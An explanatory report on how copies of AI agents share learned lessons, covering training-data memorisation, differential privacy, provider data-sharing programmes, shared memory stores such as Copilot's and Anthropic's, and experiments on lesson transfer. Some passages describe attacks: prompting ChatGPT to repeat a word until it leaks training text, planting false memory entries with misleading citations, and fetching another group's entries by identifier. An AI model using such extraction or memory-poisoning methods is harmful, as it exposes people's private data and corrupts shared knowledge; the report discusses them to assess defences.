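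In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated large amounts of text with GPT-2 and picked 1,800 passages that looked memorised. They confirmed that 604 came from the training data. Some of these contained names, phone numbers or email addresses, and some had appeared in only one document. Training later models to behave as assistants hid this memorisation but did not remove it. When Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, it eventually began to output training text, and about $200 of queries yielded more than 10,000 distinct passages. Anthropic trains Claude not to repeat personal data it may have picked up. This is sensible, but it too changes only the model's behaviour and leaves the data in the weights.

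Filters help with data in a recognisable form, such as a card number. They help much less with trade secrets, because something like a wholesaler's discount formula looks like any other line of code.

The risk also depends on how the developer trains the model. In *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) found that a model was much less likely to memorise examples used for reinforcement learning than examples it was trained to imitate. A reward carries little information about the exact wording of a session. A loop like Cursor's is therefore probably safer in this respect than one that trains the model to reproduce users' accepted code.

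### Limiting what one person's data can change

Differential privacy gives a mathematical bound on the leak. Take two sets of training data, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one includes a certain person's data and the other doesn't. A training procedure $\mathcal{A}$, which involves some randomness, is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

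The same must hold with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much one person can change the odds of any result, so a smaller value means more privacy. The number $\delta$ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where that limit fails.

Suppose training without a nurse's messages has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a model that completes a certain sentence with her phone number. If $\varepsilon = 1$, adding her messages to the training data can raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in 1,000, plus $\delta$, because $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.7.

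The developer can limit what the model reveals about any one person by capping how far that person's data can move the weights, then adding enough random noise to hide a contribution of that size. This limit holds regardless of what an attacker already knows or how they question the model.

Google uses the method in Gboard, its phone keyboard, which suggests the next word as people type. Each phone trains the small prediction model on its own text and sends only the change in the weights to a server, which averages it with changes from other phones. The typed text never leaves the phone. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) describes how Google trained the Spanish model in six days, over 2,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each. No phone took part more than once in 24 hours.

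By early 2024, Google had more than 30 such models in use, covering at least seven languages and 15 countries, according to Xu and Zhang's *Advances in Private Training for Production On-Device Language Models*. All had a $\delta$ of $10^{-10}$, but $\varepsilon$ ranged from 0.994 to 13.69. At the upper end $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 880,000, so the formula would allow the nurse's 1 in 1,000 chance to rise to a certainty. The bound describes the worst case and actual leaks are probably far smaller, but only the models near the lower end have a guarantee that is strong by itself.

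### What the noise costs

The loss of accuracy can be small for lessons that many people's data supports. The noise has to hide one person's contribution, so its size doesn't depend on how many people take part. With ten times as many people, the noise in their average is a tenth as large. The Spanish keyboard model, despite its stronger guarantee, predicted better than the one it replaced.

But Gboard's models have only a few million weights, and large models lose more capability when trained with differential privacy. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a billion-weight language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Google found no detectable memorisation in it, but judged it about as capable as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier. VaultGemma's guarantee ($\varepsilon \le 2$) also applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a person, so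 a company whose secret appeared in hundreds of sessions would get much weaker protection.

Differential privacy also prevents the other copies from learning something that only one customer's copies have discovered, and better engineering can't change this. Suppose only the wholesaler's copies have discovered the supplier's date format. A private training procedure must produce nearly the same model whether or not it includes the wholesaler's sessions, so the model can't learn the format from them. A developer who wants such discoveries in the weights has to ask the people who own those discoveries.

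### Paying customers to share

Patel expects developers to push hard for that permission. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he reasons that if models come to improve mainly through use, sessions of difficult, economically important work will be worth money. Developers may subsidise customers who let the model learn from them, much as Google gives away search, and may withhold their best models from companies that refuse.

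These subsidies already exist on a modest scale. OpenAI's *Good News! Extended* (2025) describes an offer, begun in December 2024, of free usage for some organisations that share their traffic. The offer now covers up to 1 million tokens a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones. Customers who share the data from certain fine-tuning jobs also pay less to run the resulting models. But OpenAI tells customers not to include confidential or proprietary information, and Enterprise customers can't share their traffic through the data-sharing setting. These limits exclude much of the work Patel thinks would be most valuable.

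Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* describes a similar scheme for Claude Code. An organisation can let Anthropic train on its coding sessions, and Anthropic may keep them for up to two years even if the organisation leaves. In 2025 Anthropic gave participants a discount until 31 July, but the programme's current terms list no payment.

There is less sign of developers excluding companies that refuse to share their data, as Patel predicts they will. None of the five providers makes consent to training a condition of using its best models, and GitHub promises people who opt out full use of Copilot's features. A company that refuses still gets nearly all the benefit of everyone else's data, because its own sessions barely change a model that learns from millions. This gives each company a reason to refuse, and if enough of them do, developers will have to pay more or exclude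 them.

Companies also have reasons to refuse, and a discount may not outweigh them. A model that has learned how the wholesaler prices its orders also serves the wholesaler's rivals. Patel adds that companies fear lock-in, because once a model has learned a company's ways over many months, switching to another is like firing an experienced employee and training a new one, and the provider can raise its prices. The lock-in argument applies to what the model learns about one customer, which the provider could keep in a separate adapter. A company could accept that arrangement and still refuse to let its lessons be added to the weights everyone uses.

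Customers have some power to resist pooling. In July 2026 HubSpot, which sells software for managing sales contacts, changed its terms so that it could pool customers' contact data for an AI tool that finds sales leads, and it included everyone by default. Customers protested that the data was theirs, and some said they would leave. The Next Web's *HubSpot tried to feed its AI with customer data* reports that the company dropped the plan after four days and promised to ask first in future. Threatening to leave would be harder for a customer whose AI had spent a year learning its business.

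*Memory as Asset* (Pan, Huang and Yang, 2026) proposes that individuals own the records of their work with AI and decide which groups may use them. The paper is an early draft with no experiments. Its idea fits shared stores better than weights, because the owner of a record can withdraw it from a store.

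## How do many copies write to and read from one store of lessons?

A store shared by many copies needs rules about who may add an entry, how a reader can tell whether the entry is still true, and when to delete it. When a copy notices something worth keeping, it saves an entry with a scope, which determines who else may use it, and ideally with some evidence. The store's software may merge the entry with similar ones. Copies later retrieve the entry, check it and act on it. In time, a copy, a person or a timer renews, corrects or removes it. GitHub Copilot relies on each copy to check an entry just before using it, while Anthropic offers a scheduled job that tidies the whole store.

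### An entry in GitHub Copilot's memory

GitHub opened Copilot's shared memory to all paid plans as a public preview in January 2026. Entries about a project belong to its repository, where a team keeps the code and its history. Copilot's coding agent, its code reviewer and its command-line tool all use the same entries.

GitHub explains the design with an example. A copy is reviewing a pull request, which is a set of changes that a developer proposes to add to the code. The developer has updated the same version number, v2.1.4, in three files, and the copy concludes that the three must always agree. It calls a tool that saves an entry with four fields:

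| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | Keeping the API version synchronised |
| Fact | The version must match in the client code, the server code and the documentation |
| Citations | Line 12 of the client's constants file, line 8 of the server's routes file, line 37 of the API reference |
| Reason | A mismatch can break integrations or cause subtle bugs, so later copies should know all three places |

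When another copy starts work on the repository, Copilot's software puts the most recent entries into that copy's context. The prompt tells the copy to open the cited lines before it applies an entry. If the lines support the entry, the copy can use it, for example to point out the two places a new developer missed when she changed the version only in the server code. If the lines are gone or contradict the entry, the prompt encourages the copy to save a corrected one.

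According to GitHub, Copilot deletes an entry after 28 days without use, though successfully checking and using the entry may restart the 28 days. In the original design, a copy renewed a good entry by saving it again. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* describes a newer design in which the copy upvotes good entries, downvotes outdated ones and saves replacements for them. If a user asks Copilot to forget an entry, Copilot just downvotes it. Only a repository administrator can delete it for everyone.

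Only sessions started by people with write access to the repository can create these entries. The entries apply only in that repository, and only people with read access to it can benefit from them. Copilot also stores each user's personal preferences and applies them across repositories. Since May 2026, the permission prompt has shown whether a new entry will be saved for the repository or as a personal preference (GitHub, 2026).

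GitHub considered a separate service that would remove duplicates, settle conflicts and expire old entries. It judged that this would be complex and expensive, and that copies would still have to reconcile changes when they read an entry. Programmers often work on parallel versions of a project, called branches, so an entry can be right on one branch and wrong on another. A copy can check whether an entry is right for the current branch by opening the cited lines there.

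The check can confirm only what the cited code shows. In the version example, the three lines show that the numbers match, but the copy inferred that they must match, and no line of code confirms it. The wholesaler's date format is harder to check because the supplier's requirement isn't in the wholesaler's code. A citation can show only that the ordering program writes dates as year-month-day. When the supplier replaces its system, the cited lines stay the same and the outdated entry passes. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) therefore overstates the effect of checking when it states that Copilot never uses stale or inaccurate context as a result.

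Expiry can also remove good lessons. An entry about the annual stock count would disappear eleven months before anyone needed it again. Microsoft advises teams to move stable, useful facts into project documents that people review, where they don't expire.

### How GitHub tested it

GitHub planted false entries in test repositories. The entries contradicted the code and cited lines that were irrelevant or didn't exist. In every case, the copies checked the citations, found the contradiction and corrected the entry. This is good evidence that the check catches honest mistakes and crude sabotage. But the check is designed to detect exactly this kind of false entry. A more careful attacker would cite real code that seems to support a harmful rule, and GitHub doesn't describe testing that.

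In another test, copies filled the memory by working through old tasks, and GitHub deliberately included many entries from abandoned branches. When Copilot's code reviewer then worked on newer pull requests, the memory raised the reviewer's precision (the share of its findings that were correct) by 3% and its recall (the share of real problems it found) by 4%.

GitHub also ran A/B tests with developers doing their normal work. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests with memory and 83% without. Positive feedback on the code reviewer's comments was 77% with memory and 75% without. GitHub gives a p-value below 0.00001 for both differences, so chance is very unlikely to explain them. It doesn't give the number of users or the length of the tests.

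The merge rate, like Cursor's measure of surviving edits, records what developers do with the work. The tests compared memory with no memory, so they can't separate the value of a colleague's lessons from that of a developer's own. Controlled research on transfer between users addresses this question.

### Anthropic's stores and "dreaming"

In April 2026, Anthropic added shared stores to Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents for other companies. A store is a collection of text files that a copy reads and edits as an ordinary folder. The customer can attach up to eight stores to a session. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, copies can have different access to the same store. The wholesaler could give most copies read-only access to its accounting rules, so that a mistake by one of them couldn't change the rules for every department.

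Anthropic records every change along with the session that made it, and keeps old versions for at least 30 days. To undo a change, the customer writes the earlier text back. A store holds up to 10,000 entries. They are free text, so a copy can add one without citing evidence.

Copies add entries as they work, usually without knowing what the others are adding. Anthropic's *Dreams* explains that stores therefore fill up with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. Dreaming, which Anthropic released as a research preview in May, is a scheduled process that cleans up these stores. Claude reads a store and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries with the latest information and adds lessons it finds in the transcripts. The old store is left unchanged, so customers can compare the two and discard the new one.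 They can also let dreaming update the memory without a review. A run takes minutes to a few hours, and its cost rises roughly in proportion to the number and length of the sessions.

Dreaming can find lessons that no copy would have saved. Suppose five copies each lose ten minutes to the same error from a supplier's system. Each treats it as a one-off and saves nothing, but a process that reads all five transcripts can find the pattern. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) lists three kinds of pattern that dreaming can find: recurring mistakes, shared preferences, and ways of working that many agents arrive at separately.

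The best-known figure for dreaming comes from Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, whose completion rates rose about sixfold in its own tests. This is a customer report with no published design, task list or starting rate. A rate can only rise sixfold if it starts below about 17%, so Harvey's agents must have been failing most of these tasks. Harvey mentions that the agents remembered workarounds for file types and tools, and one missing workaround can make a whole class of tasks fail. The result may well be real, but it is weak evidence of how much dreaming would help agents that already complete most of their work. Another customer, Rakuten, reports 97% fewer first-pass errors with the memory stores, also without a published design.

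### What merging and rewriting can lose

To merge entries, software has to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. *Agentsensus* (2026) describes one way to do this in a shared memory for characters in simulated stories. The system splits each new memory into single statements and converts each statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares these numbers with those of the stored statements and passes up to five close matches to a language model, which decides whether any of them is equivalent to the new statement. If one is, the system keeps the shorter text and lists the owners of both. This saves space, but the longer text may include a condition that the shorter one lacks, such as the name of the one supplier it applies to.

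A filter for duplicates can also block corrections. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested MemClaw, a commercial store that some of them had built. They wrote pairs of contradictory facts to it, such as two different regions for the same service. The duplicate filter rejected 206 of the 400 entries, often before the software could check them for contradictions. The filter treats two sentences that differ by one word as almost identical, even when that word is the correction. Some rejections came from repetitive test data. In the 90 cases where both entries passed the filter, MemClaw marked the older one as outdated every time.

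Repeatedly rewriting lessons can also make them worse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles it could already solve without memory, and had it update a list of lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles when it used the list. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds. The solutions were the same in both conditions, so the repeated updates caused the decline. Zhang and colleagues found that models grouped unlike problems together, dropped the conditions under which a lesson held, and fitted lessons too closely to a narrow set of examples.

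They also let several models manage their own memory and freely inspect, revise and delete entries. The scores are percentages of puzzles solved.

| Model | Without memory | At its best with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four improved at first and then declined, and only Claude Sonnet 5 ended up better off than it had been without memory.

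Dreaming avoids part of this problem because it rereads the transcripts and leaves the old store intact. But if a customer runs it every night on the previous night's output, the lessons are still rewritten each time. A busy fleet will soon have more than 100 sessions, so a single run can't start again from the whole history. Customers who keep their transcripts can at least test a new store on old tasks before switching to it.

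### Checking at the time of use or on a schedule

| | Checking at the time of use | Scheduled consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A few file reads for each entry used | A separate job that costs more as it reads more sessions |
| Freshness | As current as the evidence the copy opens | As current as the last run |
| Can notice | Cited evidence that has changed or disappeared | Duplicates, contradictions and patterns across sessions |
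| Can miss | Changes outside the cited evidence, and lessons nobody saved | Anything since the last run, and details lost in rewriting |

Checking takes little time when it means reading a few lines, and GitHub measured no significant delay. It takes longer when a model has to judge each entry. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports about 2.1 seconds for a lookup that drops entries already marked as replaced, and 16 to 18 seconds for methods that had a model rank or verify the results. However, the fast lookup works only if something marks the old entry when the new one arrives.

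A copy may also follow an outdated lesson because it didn't check the source. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models six notes left by an earlier agent and let them look up the sources of only two. One note was a warning not to repeat a discount because it had lost customers. In some runs, a newer record had withdrawn the warning, and a model would find this out if it looked up that note. The models looked it up only about one time in five, and when the warning was out of date, they followed it about three quarters of the time.

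The models could use the newer record once they saw it. When Nakayashiki used one of the two lookups for the warning, the number of decisions matching the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Allowing four lookups largely solved the problem of choosing what to look up, and so did a one-sentence instruction to prioritize notes that ruled something out. Copilot's prompt includes an instruction to check every entry before using it, which should avoid the problem as long as copies follow it.

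*STALE* (2026) argues for retiring outdated entries when new information is written, so that less depends on the reader correcting them. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) recommends that agents keep stored lessons but treat each one as a hypothesis until they have checked it against the current environment. The two recommendations complement each other, since consolidation finds lessons that nobody saved and a check at the time of use catches what has changed since the last run. Even with both, the wholesaler would get no warning that its supplier had changed systems until a copy saw an order fail.

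### When two copies edit the same entry

Suppose two copies open the wholesaler's entry about the supplier at the same time. One adds that the supplier rejects orders with more than 500 lines and saves the file. The other then adds a new contact address to the text it opened earlier and saves it. The second save replaces the first, so the 500-line limit is lost without an error message. In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) had four agents write to the same entry in a system that keeps whichever version arrives last, and work disappeared silently in all 20 trials.

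The usual remedy is to check whether the entry has changed since the writer read it. Anthropic's programming interface makes this check optional. The writer can send a hash, a short code computed from the text it read, and the store then accepts the edit only if the entry's current text has the same hash. Otherwise it returns an error. According to Anthropic's reference, the error doesn't include the current text, so the writer has to read the entry again and redo the edit. Anthropic's launch post states that several agents can work on one store without overwriting each other, but the company's guide doesn't explain how that protection works when two copies save the same file through their folders.

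A copy can also make a mistake by relying on an entry that another copy has just changed. In one of Khan's examples, an agent reads a description of a database and writes a program to match it, while another agent changes the description. S-Bus records what each agent has read and rejects the program until the agent that wrote it has read the new description. In tests where agents competed heavily for the same entries, S-Bus and two established databases rejected 427,308 conflicting writes and let no corrupted ones through.

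None of this checks what the text means. When several agents wrote to one shared document, S-Bus preserved every contribution, and a language model judged the result contradictory in 100% of trials. Keeping only the latest write lowered that rate to 85.6%, because it discarded some of the conflicting text.

Some systems avoid simultaneous edits. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes Memory-R1, in which a single manager makes all the changes, and WebCoach, which adds to its memory only after a task ends. Copilot's votes and replacement entries probably avoid most overwriting too, but create occasional duplicates.

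*Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) separates the question of when other copies receive a new entry from how they reconcile conflicting versions. MemClaw made new entries searchable in about a second. In the design GitHub described in January, Copilot loads entries when a session starts, so a copy won't have lessons saved after its session began. Anthropic keeps its folders in sync during a session, but a copy has to reopen a file to see changes to it.

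### Why most stores stop at one organisation

Privacy is one reason not to share lessons between companies, as the contracts between providers and their customers show. Another is that a copy working for a different company can't open the lines that a Copilot entry cites, so it would have to take the entry on trust. Many lessons are also useless outside the company that learned them. *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026) contrasts a company's discovery that its own database needs a 30-second timeout with a fact that would help other companies: a certain release of Three.js, a public graphics library, lacks a particular shape.

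Wider sharing also increases the harm an error can do. Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, points out that a wrong fact in a team's store harms the whole team. Ding and colleagues cite research in which bias in stored records carried over to later agents. Access limits can also fail. Margalit and colleagues found that an agent restricted to one group could fetch another group's entry from MemClaw if it had the entry's identifier. After a fix the next day, all 36 repeat attempts failed.

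Wilson's proposal, written for Mozilla.ai, would let lessons move from one agent to an organisation and then to a public store called the Global Commons. Before a company's lesson became public, the company's reviewers would approve it and remove company-specific details, and reviewers for the commons would then check it again. Wilson would rely mainly on automatic filters to find personal data, because people working quickly don't reliably spot it. He also worries about companies paying to fill the commons with advice to use their own products, so he would give more weight to independent confirmation than to money staked on an entry.

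Mozilla.ai has since launched a hosted version. According to its announcement, *cq exchange*, users can keep private stores and any agent can search the commons, but at launch only Mozilla.ai could add to it.

Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, opened a public store called Stack Overflow for Agents to outside contributions in June 2026. Its launch post describes it as a beta. An agent searches the store for an answer before working one out. If it finds none and solves the problem, it drafts a post. Other agents and developers who try the solution report whether it worked and what they had to change. Contributors earn reputation for these reports but not for writing new posts (Stack Overflow, 2026). Each agent's record counts towards the reputation of the person who registered it.

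A post can be an open question, an account of a problem and its fix, or a "Blueprint", a design that others can reuse. Blueprints have to meet the highest standard because one bad design could mislead every agent that builds the same kind of system. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* (2026) reports that a person must approve each post before publication. Stack Overflow describes a weaker requirement, in which the agent is instructed to show the draft to its user. An agent that ignored this instruction would bypass the main check on a post before other companies' agents could read it.

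## How much does a lesson learned by one copy help another?

Measuring how much a copy gains from other users' lessons requires comparing it with copies that keep notes on their own user's work and never read anyone else's. GitHub's A/B tests couldn't measure this gain, but several groups ran such comparisons in 2026. Sharing usually raised the success rate by one to five percentage points, though a few gains were larger and in some cases the rate fell.

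### Sharing procedures but not preferences

Suppose two employees use copies of the same coding agent. The first employee's copy works out a good procedure for writing and testing a function, which would also help the second employee. But the first employee wants every function name to end in a certain way, and that rule would spoil the second employee's code. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared store called ShareMem that passes on the procedure and keeps the rule private.

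After a session, a language model writes down the procedure and replaces personal details with blanks. For a drinks order, the procedure includes a step to look up the user's preferred temperature but leaves out that this user likes tea hot. The model merges the new procedure with the same user's earlier ones, then uses any accepted change to add, replace or delete an entry in the shared store. When a copy starts a task, the software gives it up to five procedures, chosen from the user's own and the shared ones. The copy can look up preferences only in its own user's store.

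Baseline copies had the same limit of five procedures but could draw only on their own user's sessions, so any gain came from having better procedures to choose from. Hu and colleagues ran three benchmarks. Mind2Web tests whether a model picks the right button or field, and the right action, on recorded web pages. VitaBench 2.0 has 771 tasks, such as ordering food or booking travel, for 56 simulated users. MemoryCode checks whether new code follows rules that the user gave in earlier sessions. The table shows scores out of 100, first with the user's own procedures and then with shared ones added.

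| Model | Web steps (Mind2Web) | Assistant tasks (VitaBench 2.0) | Coding rules (MemoryCode) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 43.1 → 47.2 | 26.9 → 29.1 | 66.4 → 69.3 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 44.2 → 48.0 | 22.6 → 25.0 | 78.4 → 78.5 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 40.7 → 43.1 | 18.3 → 19.7 | 56.2 → 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.3 → 47.6 | 21.9 → 23.1 | 68.1 → 69.0 |

Sharing added 2.35 to 4.10 points on web steps, 1.25 to 2.46 on assistant tasks and 0.16 to 2.91 on coding. All twelve scores rose, so the effect is probably real. But it is small compared with giving a copy access to its own user's preferences, which added 12 to 20 points over having no memory on the assistant tasks. With Qwen, putting the user's whole history into the context beat ShareMem on those tasks.

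Sharing also helped reliability less than it helped average success. When Hu and colleagues counted only the assistant tasks that a copy completed in all three attempts, the results ranged from a gain of 1.95 points for Qwen to a loss of 0.13 points for Gemini.

A simpler design gives every copy the same page of advice. In *FedSkillGit* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026), ten simulated organisations improved one shared document of rules. In each round, three of them worked through their own tasks and proposed edits, which a server merged into a new version. All ten then tested that version on private tasks, and the server published it only if the overall score didn't fall.

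Lan and colleagues compared a shared document with documents that organisations had each improved alone, using three models on three kinds of question: general knowledge, research-level mathematics and scanned documents. The shared document scored higher in all nine comparisons, by 1.6 to 10.1 points and by 4.3 on average. It also typically came within a point of a document written from everyone's raw sessions, so keeping those sessions private had little effect on scores.

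The largest gain came from Gemini 3 Flash on general-knowledge questions. The model scored 79.2 with no document and 87.3 with the shared document, but averaged only 77.2 when organisations worked alone. Rules drawn from one organisation's few tasks had apparently misled the model, and testing each version of the shared document on ten organisations' tasks would tend to remove such rules.

### Copies that work in different places

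In the household simulation ALFWorld, an agent reads a description of a room and types commands to complete a job such as putting a clean cloth on the countertop. In *MemCo*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026) let four agents gather experience in different parts of the simulation. Each agent kept local details, such as where the kettle stood, in its own memory. General lessons, such as cleaning an object before putting it away, could go into a shared memory.

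A lesson entered the shared memory only if enough attempts supported it. If $s$ attempts bear on a lesson and a share $p$ of them support it, MemCo gives it the score

$$W = \frac{sp + \frac{z^2}{2} - z\sqrt{sp(1-p) + \frac{z^2}{4}}}{s + z^2}$$

This is the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of how often the lesson holds. The constant $z$, which sets the degree of caution, was about 1.645. The software kept only lessons that scored at least 0.35. A lesson that succeeds on its first attempt scores 0.27, which is too low to be added. A second success raises the score to 0.43, and the software adds it. If the third attempt fails, the score falls to 0.25 and the software removes the lesson.

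In ALFWorld room layouts that none of the agents had seen, copies of Qwen3-32B completed 89.6% of tasks using only their own memory, 97.1% using only the shared memory and 97.9% using both. In familiar layouts, they completed 96.1% with the shared memory alone and 97.4% with both. Most of the gain in new layouts therefore came from general lessons in the shared memory, and local details added a little. That gain of about eight points is among the largest in this literature, but it comes from a single frozen set of memories, and ALFWorld repeats the same few kinds of task in every layout.

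Liao and colleagues also compared MemCo with prompting alone and with four other memory systems. MemCo had the highest accuracy in 10 of 12 settings, but the systems differ in many ways besides sharing. Memory didn't always help. On a set of planning puzzles, GPT-4o-mini scored 57.8% with no stored memory and 55.6% with MemCo.

### Small models with a central server

In *CoMIC* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), sharing more than doubled the success rate of agents running a weak model, but the rate stayed below 8%. The agents ran Mistral-7b, a small model from 2023, and sent records of their work to a central server, where a stronger DeepSeek model reviewed them and sent advice back. Across five sets of long puzzles and text games, average success rose from 3.0% when the agents worked alone to 6.5% with shared advice. When an agent running GPT-4 Turbo also contributed its sessions, the small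 agents reached 7.5%.

The rise to 6.5% came entirely from Blocksworld, where success went from zero to 20%, or about two of its ten puzzles. Success elsewhere stayed the same or fell. The agents also completed a smaller share of subgoals in three of the five sets, with a drop from 37.7% to 32.1% in one. Wang and colleagues explain that the server had poor evidence to summarise because most of the small agents' sessions failed. In two of those three sets, the stronger agent's sessions helped the small agents complete more subgoals than they did alone.

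Some of the benefit may also have come from the DeepSeek reviewer's own knowledge. Separating this from the value of other copies' experience would have required a reviewer that advised each agent using only that agent's own sessions.

### What decides whether a lesson transfers

A shared lesson helps most when the receiver has no experience of its own. In the main web test, Hu and colleagues gave all the training examples for a website to one simulated user and the test tasks for that website to another, so no user had practised on the site they were tested on. In further tests with Qwen, they divided the same tasks among users in other ways.

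| Test tasks for which the user had experience of the same site | Gain from sharing, in points |
|---|---|
| 0% | +4.10 |
| 50% | +1.30 |
| 99% | −0.13 |

Random assignment produced the middle row, so the gains on web steps in the main results come from an arrangement that favours sharing. Users whose work overlaps by chance would probably gain less. The wholesaler's copies would benefit most in their first weeks with a new supplier, if other copies had already dealt with that supplier.

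The quality of the source matters as much. The web procedures came from human demonstrations, but a fleet has to learn mostly from its own copies' attempts, which include mistakes. When Hu and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with unfiltered recordings of the model's attempts, the score with sharing fell from 46.6 to 40.7, and the score without sharing fell from 41.9 to 40.4. The advantage of sharing therefore shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3.

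Selecting good attempts restored much of this advantage. In another test, copies began with empty stores and saved a session only if enough of its steps were correct. As the requirement rose from half the steps to nearly all of them, sharing's lead over working alone grew from 0.7 to 3.1 points. A strict filter leaves a single user few sessions to learn from, and other users' sessions can make up for the shortage. But the score with sharing peaked at 39.0 and fell to 37.8 under the strictest rule, which only about 34 sessions passed. The filter also required a record of the correct steps, which is usually unavailable in deployment.

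A weaker model can also produce a good record. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, Kim, He and colleagues (2026) built one store for 34 different models. They cut successful sessions into five-step excerpts, and when a model requested help, the store returned the excerpt that best matched its situation. Average success in ALFWorld rose from 47% without the store to 55% with it. It reached 64% when a small ranking program, trained on which excerpts had helped, selected them. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, average success rose from 18% to 20%, or about two more tasks out of 88.

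These figures compare the store with no memory, so they don't isolate the value of other models' experience. But Kim and colleagues also compared pairs of models and found that the benefit barely depended on whether the model that supplied the records was stronger or weaker than the one that read them. This is probably because the store held only successes. For example, a weak model's record of finding a cup in a cabinet is as useful as any other model's.

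Differences between models can still limit how much a shared lesson helps. *FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that ran different models and agent software, and reported that a library of skills adapted to each agent beat one common library by 12.2% on average. These differences should matter less for copies of one model running the same software.

How similar two tasks must be for a lesson from one to help with the other depends on the kind of work. In ALFWorld, Kim and colleagues measured 63% success with excerpts from the same type of task and 60% with excerpts from other types only, compared with 47% without memory. ALFWorld's household tasks share many steps, such as finding an object and carrying it somewhere. On a set of 47 WebArena tasks, success was 28% with excerpts from the same type of task and 19% with excerpts from other types only. In both benchmarks,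 success was highest when both kinds of excerpts were allowed.

How much a lesson helps also depends on what it teaches. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test of three requests before and after one round of learning. The score for saving a report rose from 28% to 100%, because the agent had been missing facts such as the right folder and format. The score for working out deadlines, which takes more judgement, rose only from 41% to 48%. This fits Patel's point about the saxophone, since a written note can supply a missing fact far more easily than a skill.

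### Why a larger store can help less

A copy can use only a few lessons at a time, so each useless entry it retrieves takes the place of a better one. On three sets of coding tasks, Hu and colleagues compared ShareMem's edited stores with stores that only added entries. Both had a limit of five procedures per task.

| Task set | Edited store: entries | Edited store: score | Add-only store: entries | Add-only store: score |
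|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 69.3 | 462 | 62.7 |
| B | 17 | 66.9 | 467 | 65.7 |
| C | 1 | 71.7 | 493 | 68.6 |

In set C, a store with a single procedure beat one with 493. The add-only stores contained many near-duplicates, which could fill all five places with much the same advice. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the add-only version also wrote new entries without seeing the existing ones. The set C result also suggests that users had little to teach one another about coding beyond one general procedure.

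Giving the copy room for more records doesn't solve the problem. On the web tasks, scores rose as the limit on retrieved procedures went from one to five, then levelled off. The share of retrieved procedures that came from the right website fell from 95% at a limit of five to 68% at ten. In MemCo, adding five local and five shared records to every prompt, without fitting them to the current step, lowered success by 10.7 points in familiar layouts and 16.1 in new ones.

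Retrieving other users' preferences is especially harmful. Hu and colleagues tested a version that showed copies these preferences, labelled by owner, with an instruction not to apply them. It scored below ShareMem on average with all four models, on both the assistant and the coding tasks. One copy ordered a hot milk tea because another user had done so, although its own user wanted extra ice. A model that audited the failures confirmed such mix-ups in about 3.5% of the failures where a copy had seen other users' preferences, and in 10.7% for Gemma on coding. Labels and instructions weren't enough to prevent them, which supports ShareMem's stricter rule that a copy can't open another user's preferences.

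### What the experiments leave out

All of these experiments simulated users instead of following a real fleet, and most comparisons involved between three and a few dozen users. Their tasks came from the same benchmark, so the tasks were probably more alike than the work of a hospital and a wholesaler. The software can also use a benchmark to check whether an attempt succeeded, but in real use a store of shared lessons would have to rely on signals such as users' reactions, which Kongsilp found could mislead a model badly.

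The tests were also short. Ma and colleagues simulated eight users for six days, with the software improving a shared set of skills each night. Scores in four areas rose by 6 to 12 points from the first day, but the study had no comparison group of users who learned alone. In two of the areas, the whole gain appeared after the first night, and the software rejected every later change it tested in those areas. Six days is too short to tell whether new kinds of work would produce further gains, or how well a shared set of skills would keep working as websites and suppliers change over many months.

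No one tested the strongest models of late 2026 either. Most of the models tested were small or built for low cost, so the results could overstate or understate how much shared lessons would help a stronger model. A stronger model needs less help finding its way around a website, so many of the shared procedures in these tests might be worth little to it. But it may also write better lessons and choose among them more carefully. Even a very capable model can't know a supplier's unpublished date format until a copy discovers it or someone provides it.

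## What happens when copies learn lessons that conflict?

Copies that do different work will sometimes learn conflicting lessons. One of the wholesaler's copies may record that a supplier wants dates as year-month-day, while another records that the same supplier wants day/month/year. A person or a program has to work out why the lessons conflict before either can help the other copies, because each cause needs a different remedy.

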